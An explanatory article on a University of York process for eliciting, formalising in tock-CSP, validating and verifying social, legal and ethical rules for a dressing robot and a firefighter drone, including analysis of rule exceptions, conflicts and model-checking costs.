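# Sinem Getir Yaman's process for eliciting, validating and verifying social, legal and ethical rules for autonomous agents

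## What the process is for, and how experts turn principles into rules

A SLEEC rule is a concrete rule that applies a social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural norm to one robot or piece of software. Sinem Getir Yaman and colleagues at the University of York have built a process for collecting such rules from experts, translating them into a formal language, checking them against each other, and then checking a robot's design against them.

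A robot's engineers have to decide months ahead, and in writing, how it should handle situations that a human carer would resolve in a second or two. For example, a robot that helps a person with a physical impairment to dress at home may also control the curtains. If the person is undressed and tells the robot to open them, obeying may let the neighbours see in, but refusing would overrule an adult about their own window. A human carer would probably say something and reach for a dressing gown.

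An autonomous agent is a robot or program that senses its surroundings and picks its actions without a person directing each one. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or avoid. A formal specification puts requirements into a language with an exact mathematical meaning, so that software can work out their consequences. Model checking automatically explores every state of a finite model to see whether a property holds.

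UNESCO, the OECD, the engineering body IEEE and others have published principles for AI. But as Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, a principle such as respect for privacy gives an engineer very little help in deciding what a particular agent should do in a specific situation.

### The four stages and who does the work

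The process begins with eliciting rules (finding out from people what the agent ought to do) and ends with verifying a design. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) take the elicitation step from earlier work and supply all the later steps in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*.

| Stage | Who does it | What comes out |
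|---|---|---|
| Elicit | Lawyers, ethicists, psychologists, engineers, users and carers, in discussion | Rules in ordinary English |
| Formalise | Experts write the rules in a restricted, English-like language; software translates them | Rules in tock-CSP, a mathematical language for processes that interact over time |
| Validate | A model checker compares the rules with each other; experts repair them | A set of rules without clashes or duplicates |
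| Verify | Developers supply a model of the agent's design; a model checker tests it against each rule | A pass, or a sequence of events that leads to the failure |

Results go back to the experts at two points. If validation finds conflicting or redundant rules, the experts revise the set, and the team formalises and validates it again until no problems remain. If verification shows that a design breaks a rule, the developers may only need to fix the design. Getir Yaman and colleagues also take these failures to the experts, because another requirement on the robot may have to change instead.

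Developers with the right training can write the design model in tock-CSP by hand, but it is easier to draw the control software in RoboChart, a diagram language for robots, and let a tool generate the model.

Getir Yaman is lead author of the 2025 article, with Pedro Ribeiro, Ana Cavalcanti, Radu Calinescu and Colin Paterson from York's computer science department and Beverley Townsend from its law school. She submitted a preprint, *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements*, on 7 July 2023. The *Journal of Systems and Software* received the manuscript that November, published the revised article online in October 2024 and included it in a 2025 volume.

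The elicitation method originated separately, in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022), a philosophy paper. Getir Yaman is not among its eight authors, but Townsend, Paterson, Calinescu and Cavalcanti worked on both elicitation and the validation and verification of rules. The group has since taught the two parts as one method. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and Calinescu, 2023) presents a tutorial that runs from elicitation to verification. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tutorial on the same material, still with the dressing robot as the example.

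### The two agents

The 2025 article applies the process to a firefighter drone and a dressing robot, both of which the team adapted from published research. Each agent's capabilities, meaning what it can sense or do, determine what its rules can refer to.

The drone uses a thermal camera to look for a fire at a warehouse and a depth camera to locate it. It then reports to a remote human operator and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. It can also sound an alarm, fly home, measure the temperature and wind strength, and detect whether a person is nearby. The SLEEC concerns include the loud low-battery alarm, which may go off next to somebody, and the video sent to the operator, which may show bystanders who never agreed to appear in it.

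The dressing robot helps its user put on a garment such as a gown or coat. Getir Yaman and colleagues cite a figure that over 80% of people in skilled nursing homes need daily help with dressing, though their robot serves someone who lives independently. The robot has more ways to gather information about people than the drone does. Cameras estimate the user's pose and the path of their limbs, and a smart watch gives health readings and detects falls. The robot can talk, understand speech, take commands on a touch screen, and relay voice or video to a support team. Through the home automation system, it reads the room temperature and controls the lights and curtains. In the 2022 version, machine-learning components can also look for distress in the user's voice and face, which affects how the robot handles the curtains.

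### From autonomy to a rule about curtains

Townsend and colleagues divide elicitation into five stages. They start by collecting a wide range of principles. The core of their list is the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence (not doing harm), benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They add others, including autonomy and privacy, from bioethics, human-rights instruments, professional codes, religious doctrine and custom. They leave open the utilitarian objection that all the other principles derive from benevolence, because they aim for coverage and a derived principle is still worth holding a robot to.

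One norm can also have several kinds of implications. The examples listed under dignity are addressing a user as Professor or Rabbi if the user prefers it (social), keeping personal information confidential (legal), letting people make their own tea if they have said they want to (ethical), leaving doors open to make moving about easier (empathetic), and helping with religious vestments during dressing (cultural).

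Autonomy is the relevant principle for the curtains. A robot cannot execute autonomy, so the second stage is to find proxies, which are actionable stand-ins for a principle. The stakeholders choose two for autonomy, the user's consent and the user's instructions. Non-maleficence divides into physical and psychological health, and privacy into what people can see and what they can find out.

Roboticists then explain what the robot can do, and the group works out which capabilities relate to which proxies. This step limits the rules, because a rule about distress is useless if the robot cannot detect distress. It can also raise concerns about the hardware. For example, a motion sensor that uses a camera raises many more privacy concerns than one that uses infrared or ultrasound. Combining the proxy "following instructions" with the capability "curtain control" gives a preliminary rule that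 the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

In the third stage, the group looks for concerns, which are points where following the rule could damage some other norm. Here the concern is privacy, because the user may not be dressed. The group keeps the rule and marks it for extension. Formal impact assessments and lawyers can help with this search. Townsend and colleagues note that a robot that recognises emotions may have a legal duty to disclose that it does so under the EU AI Act, which was still a proposal at the time.

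By the fourth stage, autonomy is a reason to open the curtains and privacy is a reason to keep them shut. Townsend and colleagues call this a conflict. (In the validation stage, "conflict" has a narrower meaning: two rules can lead to a situation where the agent cannot obey both.) They resolve it by salience, the importance stakeholders give a norm in that context. When someone is getting dressed, privacy matters more, so they add a defeater to the rule, an "unless" clause that cancels the rule's response or replaces it with another. If the user is undressed, the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains why.

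In the last stage, the rule-writers record how each change affects the norms, and they can grade an impact as high, moderate or low in severity. In their table, they class this first defeater as ethical and social, and mark it as bad for autonomy and psychological health but good for privacy and explainability. A user may become very upset when a machine refuses a simple request, and the rule-writers rate that harm as high. Because of it, they return to the search for concerns and add a second defeater, which has the robot open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. They mark this change as good for autonomy and psychological health but bad for privacy.

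The loop could continue indefinitely. For example, one could add a clause for night-time with the lights off, when nobody outside can see in. Townsend and colleagues stop when it is reasonably obvious that further refinement would not improve the rule, or when more argument would not increase anyone's confidence in it.

The finished rule is open to dispute, and its explicit wording helps people see what they might object to. Someone who wants the curtains open will learn that asking calmly fails and getting upset works, which is an odd lesson for a person who depends on the robot every day. The second defeater also relies on the robot's estimate of distress, which involves emotion recognition, and another rule in the same table requires the robot to tell the user when it uses emotion recognition. In a neighbouring example, the robot closes the curtains before dressing the user unless they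 are on the third floor or above, but that exception would no longer protect the user's privacy if a block of flats were built across the road.

The SLEEC labels also look fairly loose. The 2022 paper labels the curtain rule ethical and social, while the 2025 article labels a version with deadlines (60 seconds to open and 30 to refuse) cultural and empathetic. The difference matters little, because a rule in the formal language consists of an identifier, a trigger and a response, and the labels are notes for human readers.

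### Whether rules can carry a principle, and who gets to decide

Privacy is much broader than a rule about curtains, as Townsend and colleagues concede. They claim only that rules can give practical substance to certain key features of a principle, and that a set of privacy rules need not cover everything that respect for privacy involves. This is sensible, but every later stage of the process works on the rules alone, so a robot can pass by meeting only the features of privacy that somebody thought to write down.

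Proxies probably cause most of the problems. Calinescu and colleagues give a good example from ALMI, a project that built a home-assistance robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. When the robot finds its user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user does not assent, in which case it must hold off for a set time. The rule-writers had used lack of assent as their proxy for autonomy. But an unconscious person cannot assent, so the rule held back the call when the user needed it most. The rule-writers understood the principle, but their proxy did not distinguish refusal from silence. An analysis tool exposed the gap, and to fix it the team had to give the robot the ability to ask whether the user is okay and check for an answer.

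Under this method, stakeholders decide which norm matters more, using their considered judgement. Townsend and colleagues want a broad group that includes users, carers, advocacy groups, ethicists, lawyers, developers and members of the public. They offer no voting rule or weights, and they do not report who took part in the curtain discussion or how it went; they present the trade-offs in their own voice. The five experts whom Getir Yaman and colleagues later recruited to write rules came from ethics, law, psychology and engineering, and the article does not list a carer or a person who needs help with dressing among them. The broad participation that is meant to justify the rules therefore remains largely untested.

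Stakeholders may also disagree, which Townsend and colleagues expect and do not consider a failure. Points of agreement can help frame what remains in dispute, and further reflection may settle some of it. Where it does not, the task is to identify the cases that cannot be resolved and set a policy for how to proceed in them. This is more honest than pretending that a deeper principle will resolve them. But the robot will follow the policy like any other rule, so whoever writes it decides whether the curtains are open or shut. Townsend and colleagues do not specify who that should be.

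### How later work changes elicitation

In the 2022 method, people identify concerns through discussion. *Towards a Formal Framework for Normative Requirements Elicitation* (Feng, Marsso, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2023) uses software earlier in the process. Its tool, FormaTive, lets stakeholders write rules in a high-level language, maps them to a formal representation, and analyses them for conflicts, redundancies and concerns. It then produces feedback meant to help people understand and resolve each problem. Elicitation and validation become one loop, so an expert can learn that a rule causes trouble while they still remember the reasons for the rule. Feng, Marsso, Getir Yaman and others followed this with *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), which addresses requirements that non-technical people with different expertise and priorities typically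 define.

Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026), a team from Brazil, Canada and Italy, raise a different objection in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*. They argue that working at the level of rules leaves implicit both the stakeholders' intentions and the links between those intentions and the system's ordinary functions. In their method, people write goals first. A normative goal is a structured record with fields for its source in law or standards, its SLEEC class, the principle behind it, the proxy, and the condition that the system must reach or maintain. The same model also contains functional goals, which describe what the system is for, and adaptation goals, which describe how it should change when circumstances do. Each goal breaks down into tasks, and software uses fixed templates to turn the goals and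 tasks into SLEEC rules. For example, if an event is an obstacle to a task, the template produces a rule that forbids the system to pursue the task after that event occurs.

One test of the process used a body sensor network, a set of wearable sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs and adjusts when the patient's consent changes. The analysis found that two rules conflict if a patient cuts consent back to partial tracking during outdoor monitoring. One rule forbids the system to continue, while the other requires it to pursue the outdoor tracking within 300 seconds of the start. Two requirements engineers negotiated with the system's engineer, who objected that stopping the sensors would undermine the system's main function. The three agreed to anonymise the data and change how the network transmits it, and they removed the requirement that restricted outdoor tracking after a change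 of consent.

Silva Junior and colleagues present this as preliminary evidence that the approach helps people to negotiate, and it did get three people to a workable agreement. It also shows how the question of who decides arises in practice. A patient had withdrawn part of their consent, and the group dropped the rule that gave the withdrawal its force, with no patient present. Anyone who reads the goal model can at least see which value the group traded and for what.

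Calinescu and colleagues reorganise the process the most. They specify capabilities in a separate stage before elicitation, because capabilities affect both which norms apply and whether the robot can satisfy them. A camera, for example, makes privacy relevant, and a robot that can tell when a patient is unwell should, under a duty of care, also be able to call someone. After elicitation, the team can therefore go back to add a missing capability or remove a troublesome one. In 2022 Townsend and colleagues had mostly taken the robot's equipment as given and asked what rules it could support.

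The other change is that the team may end the process without building a robot. If the team cannot reach a stable combination of capabilities and rules, Calinescu and colleagues regard stopping as a valid and even positive outcome. Their grounds for cancelling include disagreement among stakeholders, capabilities that cost too much or do not yet exist, and an agent that is no longer useful once the team has removed everything objectionable. This partly fills the gap that Townsend and colleagues left, because the default in an irresolvable dispute is now not to build the agent. A company that has already paid for the earlier stages might not accept that default, and the paper has no example of a project that ended this way. Calinescu and colleagues also list formal stopping criteria among the open problems, so deciding when a rule has enough defeaters remains roughly as unresolved as it was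 in 2022.

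## The rule language and its exact meaning

The curtain rule from elicitation is written in English, and in English it is unclear what happens when a rule has two "unless" clauses and both conditions hold. Getir Yaman and colleagues therefore ask experts to write rules in a small language in which every keyword has a fixed translation into tock-CSP. They developed the syntax with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, who strongly preferred it to alternatives such as an if-then-else notation, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read.

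### What a rule can mention

A specification starts with a definitions block, which lists everything its rules may refer to. An event is a single happening, such as a remote operator starting the drone's camera (`CameraStart`), the battery running low (`BatteryCritical`) or the drone flying home (`GoHome`). A measure is a value the agent can read whenever it needs to. It can be true or false (`personNearby`), a number (`temperature`) or a point on an ordered scale (`windSpeed`, which runs from light through moderate to strong). A constant is a fixed parameter such as `ALARM_DEADLINE`. The team can leave its value open until they know the hardware or the user's preferences, although the model checker needs a number.

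The language treats every measure as having a known value. That is reasonable for a thermometer reading, but a robot can only estimate a user's distress. A rule still represents distress as a value on a scale, with no way to say that the user is "probably distressed". Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities in later work.

### The keywords

The drone's Rule2 protects the privacy of people near the camera:

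```
when CameraStart and personNearby
then SoundAlarm within 2 seconds
```

The word `when` introduces the trigger, which is one event and, optionally, a condition on measures. The word `then` introduces the response, and `within` sets its deadline. The alarm needs a deadline because it warns people that the drone is recording, and a late warning would come after the camera had filmed them.

The alarm may not sound in time, perhaps because the loudspeaker is broken or another rule forbids loud noise so close to a person. A variant, Rule2_a, covers this by adding `otherwise GoHome`, which means the drone has to fly home if two seconds pass without an alarm.

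A response can also be a prohibition. The drone's Rule3 is `when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes`, because the operators may be standing at the home base and should not have a blaring drone land next to them. `within` sets the length of the ban. The language requires a time limit on every prohibition, because an open-ended one would disable the capability permanently. Without the limit in Rule3, a single alarm would stop the drone from ever going home again. An earlier version of the language was looser. *Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Burholt and colleagues, 2023) includes a rule that forbids opening the curtains when the user is undressed and gives no time limit.

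The last keyword, `unless`, introduces a defeater. It takes a condition on measures and, optionally, a new response, and that option causes most of the difficulty in the language.

### Processes, tocks and traces

CSP, short for communicating sequential processes, is a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1978 for systems whose parts run side by side and interact. A process describes which events may happen and in what order. For example, in `SoundAlarm → Skip`, the alarm may sound and is followed by `Skip`, the process that ends immediately. Events take no time and have no parts. The dialect tock-CSP adds an event called tock, which marks the passing of one unit of time. The York tool sets that unit to one second.

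A trace is one possible sequence of events. In the following trace, the operator starts the camera, the drone reads that somebody is nearby, one second passes and the alarm sounds:

```
CameraStart, personNearby.true, tock, SoundAlarm
```

The translation turns each rule into a trigger process followed by a monitoring process, after which the rule starts again. For Rule2, the trigger process waits for `CameraStart` and then reads `personNearby` with a deadline of zero tocks, so no time can pass between the event and the reading. If nobody is nearby, it goes back to waiting; otherwise it ends and the monitoring process starts. Until then, the alarm may sound for other reasons, because a rule restricts nothing before its trigger occurs.

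The monitoring process for Rule2 is `2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)`, which allows at most two tocks before the alarm. A drone that lets a third second pass without sounding the alarm produces a trace that the rule does not allow, and software can search for such traces. The translation of Rule2_a uses a timed interrupt, so after exactly two tocks, a process that waits for `GoHome` replaces the one that waits for the alarm.

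A response without a deadline is a weak requirement. If a rule has `then SoundAlarm` and no `within`, its process lets any amount of time pass before the alarm, so a drone that postpones the alarm forever produces only permitted traces. The translation is stricter than the English in another respect, because a monitoring process blocks the other events that the rule mentions while it waits for its response. If a rule currently calls for `GoHome` and mentions `SoundAlarm` elsewhere, the alarm cannot sound until the drone has set off for home.

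### Rule4 and the order of exceptions

Rule4 takes a different view of the camera from Rule2:

```
when CameraStart then SoundAlarm
unless personNearby then GoHome
unless temperature > 35
```

When the camera starts, the drone should sound its alarm. If a person is nearby, probably a firefighter, a loud alarm would be antisocial, so the drone should go home instead. If the air is hotter than 35°C, there is presumably a fire, which outweighs any worry about filming bystanders, so the rule requires nothing and the drone may film freely.

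After `CameraStart`, the monitoring process reads both measures with a deadline of zero, so both values belong to the same instant. It tests the last `unless` clause first. If the temperature is above 35, it picks that clause's empty response, which the translation represents as `Skip`. It tests whether a person is nearby only if the temperature is 35 or lower.

| Person nearby? | Above 35°C? | What Rule4 requires |
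|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Go home |
| No | Yes | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing |

Later clauses therefore override earlier ones, so experts have to put the most important exception last. A clause also applies whenever its condition holds, even in situations its author didn't have in mind, so a hot afternoon disables Rule4 just as a fire does.

Another group, GSSI Robotics, has implemented the same reading. Its *Firefighter Scenario* re-encodes Rule4 for software that enforces rules while the drone is running, and gives the temperature clause an explicit "do nothing" response. In a logged run with a person nearby and a temperature of 10°C, the software issued the obligation to go home, which matches the table. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) also gives priority to the last exception.

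### The curtain rule in formal form

The curtain rule is one of the dressing robot's own numbered rules. In the formal language, it has three clauses, listed here in their written order.

| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| `when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds` | Sets the default response to a request |
| `unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest within 30 seconds` | Replaces opening with refusal |
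| `unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds` | Overrides the refusal |

Distress is on an ordered scale, and the third clause applies only when distress is above medium. RoboStar's *SLEEC-tutorial*, a package of tools and examples from York, includes a trace for a dressed user with medium distress. The trace contains the request, the two readings, one tock, and then the curtains opening, one second into the 60-second allowance.

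The formal rule is simpler than the English one but omits part of its meaning. Townsend and colleagues' English rule requires the robot to leave the curtains closed and explain why. The formal rule replaces this with a single event, `RefuseRequest`. After that event, the rule returns to its initial state until another request arrives, and in that state it doesn't restrict opening the curtains. By these definitions, a robot that refuses an undressed user's request and opens the curtains a second later has obeyed the rule. A separate, timed prohibition could prevent this.

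### A fall rule that goes quiet in an emergency

The dressing robot's Rule3 has the same shape as the drone's Rule4, but much more depends on it:

```
when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes
unless not assentToSupportCalls
unless emergency
```

Getir Yaman and colleagues explain in prose that the robot must call support after a fall and that it needs the user's assent if there is no emergency. A reader would naturally infer that in an emergency the robot must call even if the user does not assent.

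Under the published definitions, however, the rule requires nothing in an emergency, because the last clause takes priority and has no response of its own. Assent makes no difference, because the monitoring process never reaches the test for it.

| Emergency? | User assents? | Rule as printed | Rule with the repair below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Call within 1 minute | Call within 1 minute |
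| No | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing | Call within 1 minute |
| Yes | No | Nothing | Call within 1 minute |

As printed, the rule requires a call only when the person assents and is not in an emergency. It does not forbid calls in other cases, but a robot that never called anyone in an emergency would still satisfy it. The emergency clause seems meant to protect someone who is unconscious and cannot assent, the case that the ALMI team's rule missed, but it does not require the robot to call for that person.

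Whoever wrote the clause probably read the second "unless" as cancelling the first, so that the duty to call would apply again. People do use "unless" this way in English, but in the formal language a duty applies again only if the clause states it, as the last clause of the curtain rule does. Ending the rule with `unless emergency then SupportCalled within 1 minutes` would fix it.

This reading depends on the wording printed in the 2025 article, and a typesetting error would explain that wording just as well as a mistake in writing the rule. The reading doesn't depend on which version of the definitions one uses, because a bare `unless` also means that the rule imposes no restrictions in the 2023 preprint. There, Getir Yaman and colleagues translated a bare `unless` into a process that listed all the rule's events, let the response events happen without consequence, and resumed monitoring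 if the trigger occurred again. The 2025 article replaces this process with `Skip`, after which the rule returns to its trigger process. The trigger process already allows the response events and watches for the trigger, so the definitions are shorter and the robot's obligations stay the same.

### Why not use ordinary logic?

Getir Yaman and colleagues considered two more familiar formalisms. They could have used first-order logic, which describes objects and their properties, to check whether a set of rules is consistent, but in their view it would not have let them verify a robot's design by model checking. Temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", could have supported that verification but not the validation of the rule set. They chose tock-CSP because it represents both rules and robot designs as processes, so one model checker can compare rules with each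 other and with designs. They say only that the alternatives lack "immediate" support for both jobs, so they are arguing that tock-CSP is more convenient. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) later validated rules in the same language by translating them into a form of first-order logic, and Calinescu and colleagues now treat the two methods as complementary.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), a group at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy, went further. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, they argued that plain propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", is enough. They start with what "unless" means in English. They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine and read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". They reject the stronger reading, "exactly one of A and B", because "Ana attends the meeting unless she is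 in Rome" suggests that she will be absent if she is in Rome but does not rule out her attending remotely. The phrase "in which case C" then adds "if B, then C".

Applied to the curtains, this gives:

(a ∧ d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o)

The letters a, d and h mean that the robot senses that the user asks, is dressed and is highly distressed, respectively. The letters o, n and s stand for the obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to say why. The symbols ∧, ¬ and → mean "and", "not" and "if ... then". A standard solver can use this formula and the current readings to work out what the robot ought to do. For example, if the user asks while undressed and not highly distressed, n and s follow. Troquard and colleagues also ran the rule in two logic-programming systems.

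Their formula keeps both parts of the refusal, which the York version combines into one event. But it doesn't represent time, so an obligation to open the curtains means only opening them at some point, and a separate planner has to decide when. The duty to open and the duty not to open are also independent symbols, so a solver won't report a conflict between them unless someone adds a constraint that they can't both hold.

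The two groups also disagree about nested exceptions. Troquard and colleagues attach each "unless" to the response just before it, so a later exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. Suppose the drone's camera starts with nobody nearby and the temperature at 40°C. Under the York definitions, Rule4 requires nothing. Under Troquard and colleagues' main definition, the drone must sound its alarm, because the person clause fails and the temperature clause is therefore not considered. The curtain example doesn't show this difference, because under both readings the robot must open the curtains for a user who is dressed and highly distressed. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues allow a different bracketing, which matches York's.

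The printed fall rule works slightly better under their main definition. A user who assents would get a call even in an emergency, but one who cannot assent still would not. The repaired rule gives the same results under either definition, which is a good reason to write out a response for every exception.

*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) objects to treating "unless" as a separate connective equivalent to "or", because a rule with two exceptions can then be translated in two ways that are not equivalent. Under one translation either exception releases the robot from its duty, while under the other both have to hold. Troquard and colleagues largely avoid this problem by fixing a translation for the whole rule pattern, but someone still has to decide where the brackets go.

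Speed matters less for choosing between the approaches. Troquard and colleagues prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of rules is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But a modern solver should still be fast enough for the few dozen rules that one robot is likely to have.

### Five experts try the language

To test whether the language could express the rules people want, Getir Yaman and colleagues gave it to their five experts from ethics, law, psychology and engineering. Each expert began alone, and the team then encouraged them to negotiate and collaborate in further sessions. The team also encouraged them to imagine capabilities that the two agents lacked, to test the language further.

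The experts wrote 13 rules for the drone and 14 for the dressing robot. The authors added their four sample rules to the drone set, making 17, and seven artificial rules to the dressing-robot set, making 21. Nine of the 17 drone rules and eight of the experts' 14 dressing-robot rules refer to things that the modelled agents cannot do. One, for example, requires the drone to test that it is still running efficiently within 24 hours of a full charge.

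The experts had to change some of their rules because of three limits:

- They could not write a prohibition without a time limit.
- They could not join two events with "and" in a response.
- They had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with exact times.

The last of these is probably helpful, since somebody has to choose a number before the robot can act. The ban on "and" causes more problems. One drone rule has the response `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`, and one for the dressing robot has `InformUserandReferToHumanCarer`. Each name combines two actions into one event. The translation doesn't interpret names, so it treats `InformBystanderAndSprayWater` as unrelated to the `SprayWater` event in the same rule, and a separate rule about spraying water would not apply to it.

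The experts found the language intuitive and the tool easy to use, and they liked the editor's highlighting and type checking. They also liked examining rules two at a time, because a large set of problems can be overwhelming. They asked for explanations of what causes a conflict and for a guide to how the tool fits into the whole elicitation process. In an earlier trial, Getir Yaman and colleagues asked eight users, including lawyers, philosophers and roboticists, to write rules for agents in their own projects, such as autonomous cars and healthcare systems. Those users also called the language intuitive and wanted clearer messages than the model checker's raw output.

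Samples of five and eight people are very small, and neither paper reports how long the users took, how many mistakes they made or how they would have managed with another notation. The trials do show that people without a background in formal methods can express a wide range of concerns in the language. Writing rules that mean what their writers intend is harder, and nobody in either trial had to predict what a rule would require in a given situation. The fall rule suggests that some of them would have got it wrong, since the language's own designers published it with an explanation that does not match.

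## Checking the rules against each other

The five experts first wrote their rules separately, so the combined set might not have been consistent. In the validation stage, FDR, a model checker for CSP, compares the rules two at a time to find conflicts and redundant rules.

### When two rules conflict

Getir Yaman and colleagues test a pair of rules by running their processes in parallel. An event that appears in both rules can happen only when both allow it, while an event that appears in only one depends on that rule alone. A third process supplies the same measure values to both rules, so they cannot, for example, respond to different temperatures at the same moment.

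The two rules do not conflict if, after every trace that both allow, some event other than tock can still happen, perhaps after a wait. A pair can fail this test through a deadlock, in which nothing can happen and even time cannot pass, or a timed deadlock, in which time passes but no other event can ever happen again.

The article's first example adds a rule about the drone's battery:

```
RuleA when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25
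      then GoHome within 1 minutes
```

If the battery is nearly flat and the air is cool, there is probably no fire, so RuleA sends the drone home to save it for later. This conflicts with Rule3, which bans going home for five minutes after the alarm sounds. In FDR's counterexample, the battery becomes critical while the air is at 20°C, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and another 47 seconds pass. At 60 seconds, RuleA lets no more time pass until the drone goes home, but Rule3 forbids going home until second 313. A real drone can't stop time, so it would have to break one of the rules.

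The drone could have avoided this by leaving during the first 13 seconds. The rules still conflict under the definition, because a sequence that both allow leads to a dead end. If the alarm had sounded just before the battery warning, leaving promptly would not have been an option.

RuleC and RuleD produce a timed deadlock. Both apply when the battery becomes critical, and neither sets a deadline.

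| Person nearby? | Above 35°C? | RuleC requires | RuleD requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Start the camera | Start the camera |
| Yes | No | Go home | Sound the alarm |
| No | Yes | Sound the alarm | Go home |
| Yes | Yes | Sound the alarm | Go home |

In FDR's counterexample, a person is nearby and the temperature is 33°C. RuleC waits for the drone to go home and meanwhile blocks the alarm, because the alarm appears elsewhere in the rule. RuleD waits for the alarm and blocks going home, so seconds pass and neither event can happen.

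In English, these two rules hardly conflict, since a drone can fly home with its alarm on. The conflict comes from strictly translating rules whose responses are still pending. The conflict is probably still worth showing to an expert, because two people who wrote these rules would disagree about what the drone should do first.

The printed definition also misses conflicts that arise when a measure changes, because the process that supplies the measures stores the first value of each one and repeats it from then on. Suppose one rule sends the drone home within a minute if the temperature is below 25°C, and another bans going home for five minutes if it is above 35°C. With a fixed temperature, the two rules never apply together, although a fire could heat the air from below 25°C to above 35°C in seconds. The software may well catch such cases, because Getir Yaman and colleagues say elsewhere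 in the article that their implementation lets measures change in every time unit.

### When a rule adds nothing

A rule is redundant if another rule already imposes all its restrictions. FDR tests for this by checking whether the rule allows every trace (sequence of events) that the other rule allows, with the same measure values. It runs this test only on pairs of rules that share an event and do not conflict.

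The simplest case of a redundant rule is Rule1, which is the same as Rule2, the camera alarm rule, but without the two-second deadline. Any alarm that satisfies Rule2 also satisfies Rule1, so the team can delete Rule1. They still need Rule2, because an alarm after three seconds would satisfy Rule1 but break Rule2. A redundant rule does no harm and may help people see what the other rules imply, but checking a robot's design against it would be wasted work.

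### What the checks found

The drone's 17 rules contained eight conflicting pairs and 22 redundant pairs. Together, these make up more than a fifth of the 136 possible pairs. The dressing robot's 21 rules contained three conflicts and six redundancies.

Getir Yaman and colleagues showed the experts every flagged pair in a session of about two hours. They asked whether the experts understood the problem, then asked them to propose a fix. The experts could remove a rule, modify it, combine it with another or leave it alone.

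The drone can do so little that the experts had written similar rules, which caused most of the redundancies. They removed five rules, combined a couple of others and reorganised some "unless" clauses. To resolve the conflicts, they removed two more rules, split one in two and agreed on common names for events and measures, which left nine rules.

The dressing robot's conflicts arose because experts had written the same rule using different names for the same capability. The article does not explain how this leads to a conflict. One likely reason is that the checker treats two names for one measure as independent, so it can make one true and the other false. The experts deleted one rule from each conflicting pair, removed three more to deal with the redundancies, and revised one defeater. The article gives the number of remaining rules as 16, but six deletions from 21 would leave 15, so it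 may count one deletion twice.

The experts confirmed every flagged pair as a real problem. The project team and the experts also searched the rules by hand for problems the tool had missed, but the article doesn't include a count of what they found. So there is good evidence that the tool raises few false alarms, but very little about how many problems it misses. The totals also include the authors' own rules, such as Rule1 and Rule2, so at least one redundancy was deliberate.

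### How the cost grows

In theory, the number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of rules, but pairs with no event in common need no check. To measure the effect, the team built four sets from the dressing robot's rules, choosing the smaller sets so that their rules overlapped as much as possible.

| Rules | Pairs to check | All possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 45 |
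| 15 | 32 | 105 |
| 21 | 49 | 210 |

They then made copies of each set with every deadline two, four and eight times longer, and ran all 16 sets on a large server with a six-hour limit. With the original deadlines, checking a set for both conflicts and redundancies took at most 2,300 seconds, or 38 minutes. The maximum rose to 5,517 seconds when the deadlines were doubled and to 19,123 seconds, more than five hours, when they were quadrupled. With deadlines eight times longer, the redundancy check on the 49 pairs did not finish in six hours.

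Conflict checks were about two to 20 times faster than redundancy checks. A conflict check searches one combined process for dead ends, which FDR does very efficiently, while a redundancy check has to compare two processes.

Longer deadlines take more computation to check because a waiting process needs a separate state for each second that may pass. Measures multiply the number of states, since their values can change every second and the checker has to cover every combination. Two yes-or-no measures and a three-point distress scale have 12 combinations. Adding a temperature between 0 and 40 degrees raises that to 492.

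The model must be finite, so someone also has to choose a range for each numerical measure. The article's example is 0 to 35. With that range, the checker would never reach the last clause of Rule4, which applies above 35°C.

Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest three remedies:

- Let one tock stand for the largest unit that divides all the deadlines in a pair. RuleA and Rule3 have limits of one and five minutes, so a tock could last a minute, and the conflict would still show up.
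- Exclude combinations of measures that cannot occur, which requires somebody to write down assumptions about the environment.
- Check different pairs in parallel, for example on cloud computers.

The first remedy was not yet in their tools, and it helps less when deadlines differ widely. A pair of rules with time limits of 45 seconds and 24 hours, both of which appear in the experts' drone rules, would still need 1,920 tocks.

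Waiting 38 minutes is no problem during development, and Getir Yaman's team expects an agent to have tens of rules rather than hundreds. The figures suggest that long deadlines are a bigger constraint than long lists of rules, though one agent is too little evidence to be sure. The eightfold test only raised a two-minute limit to 16 minutes, far short of a day.

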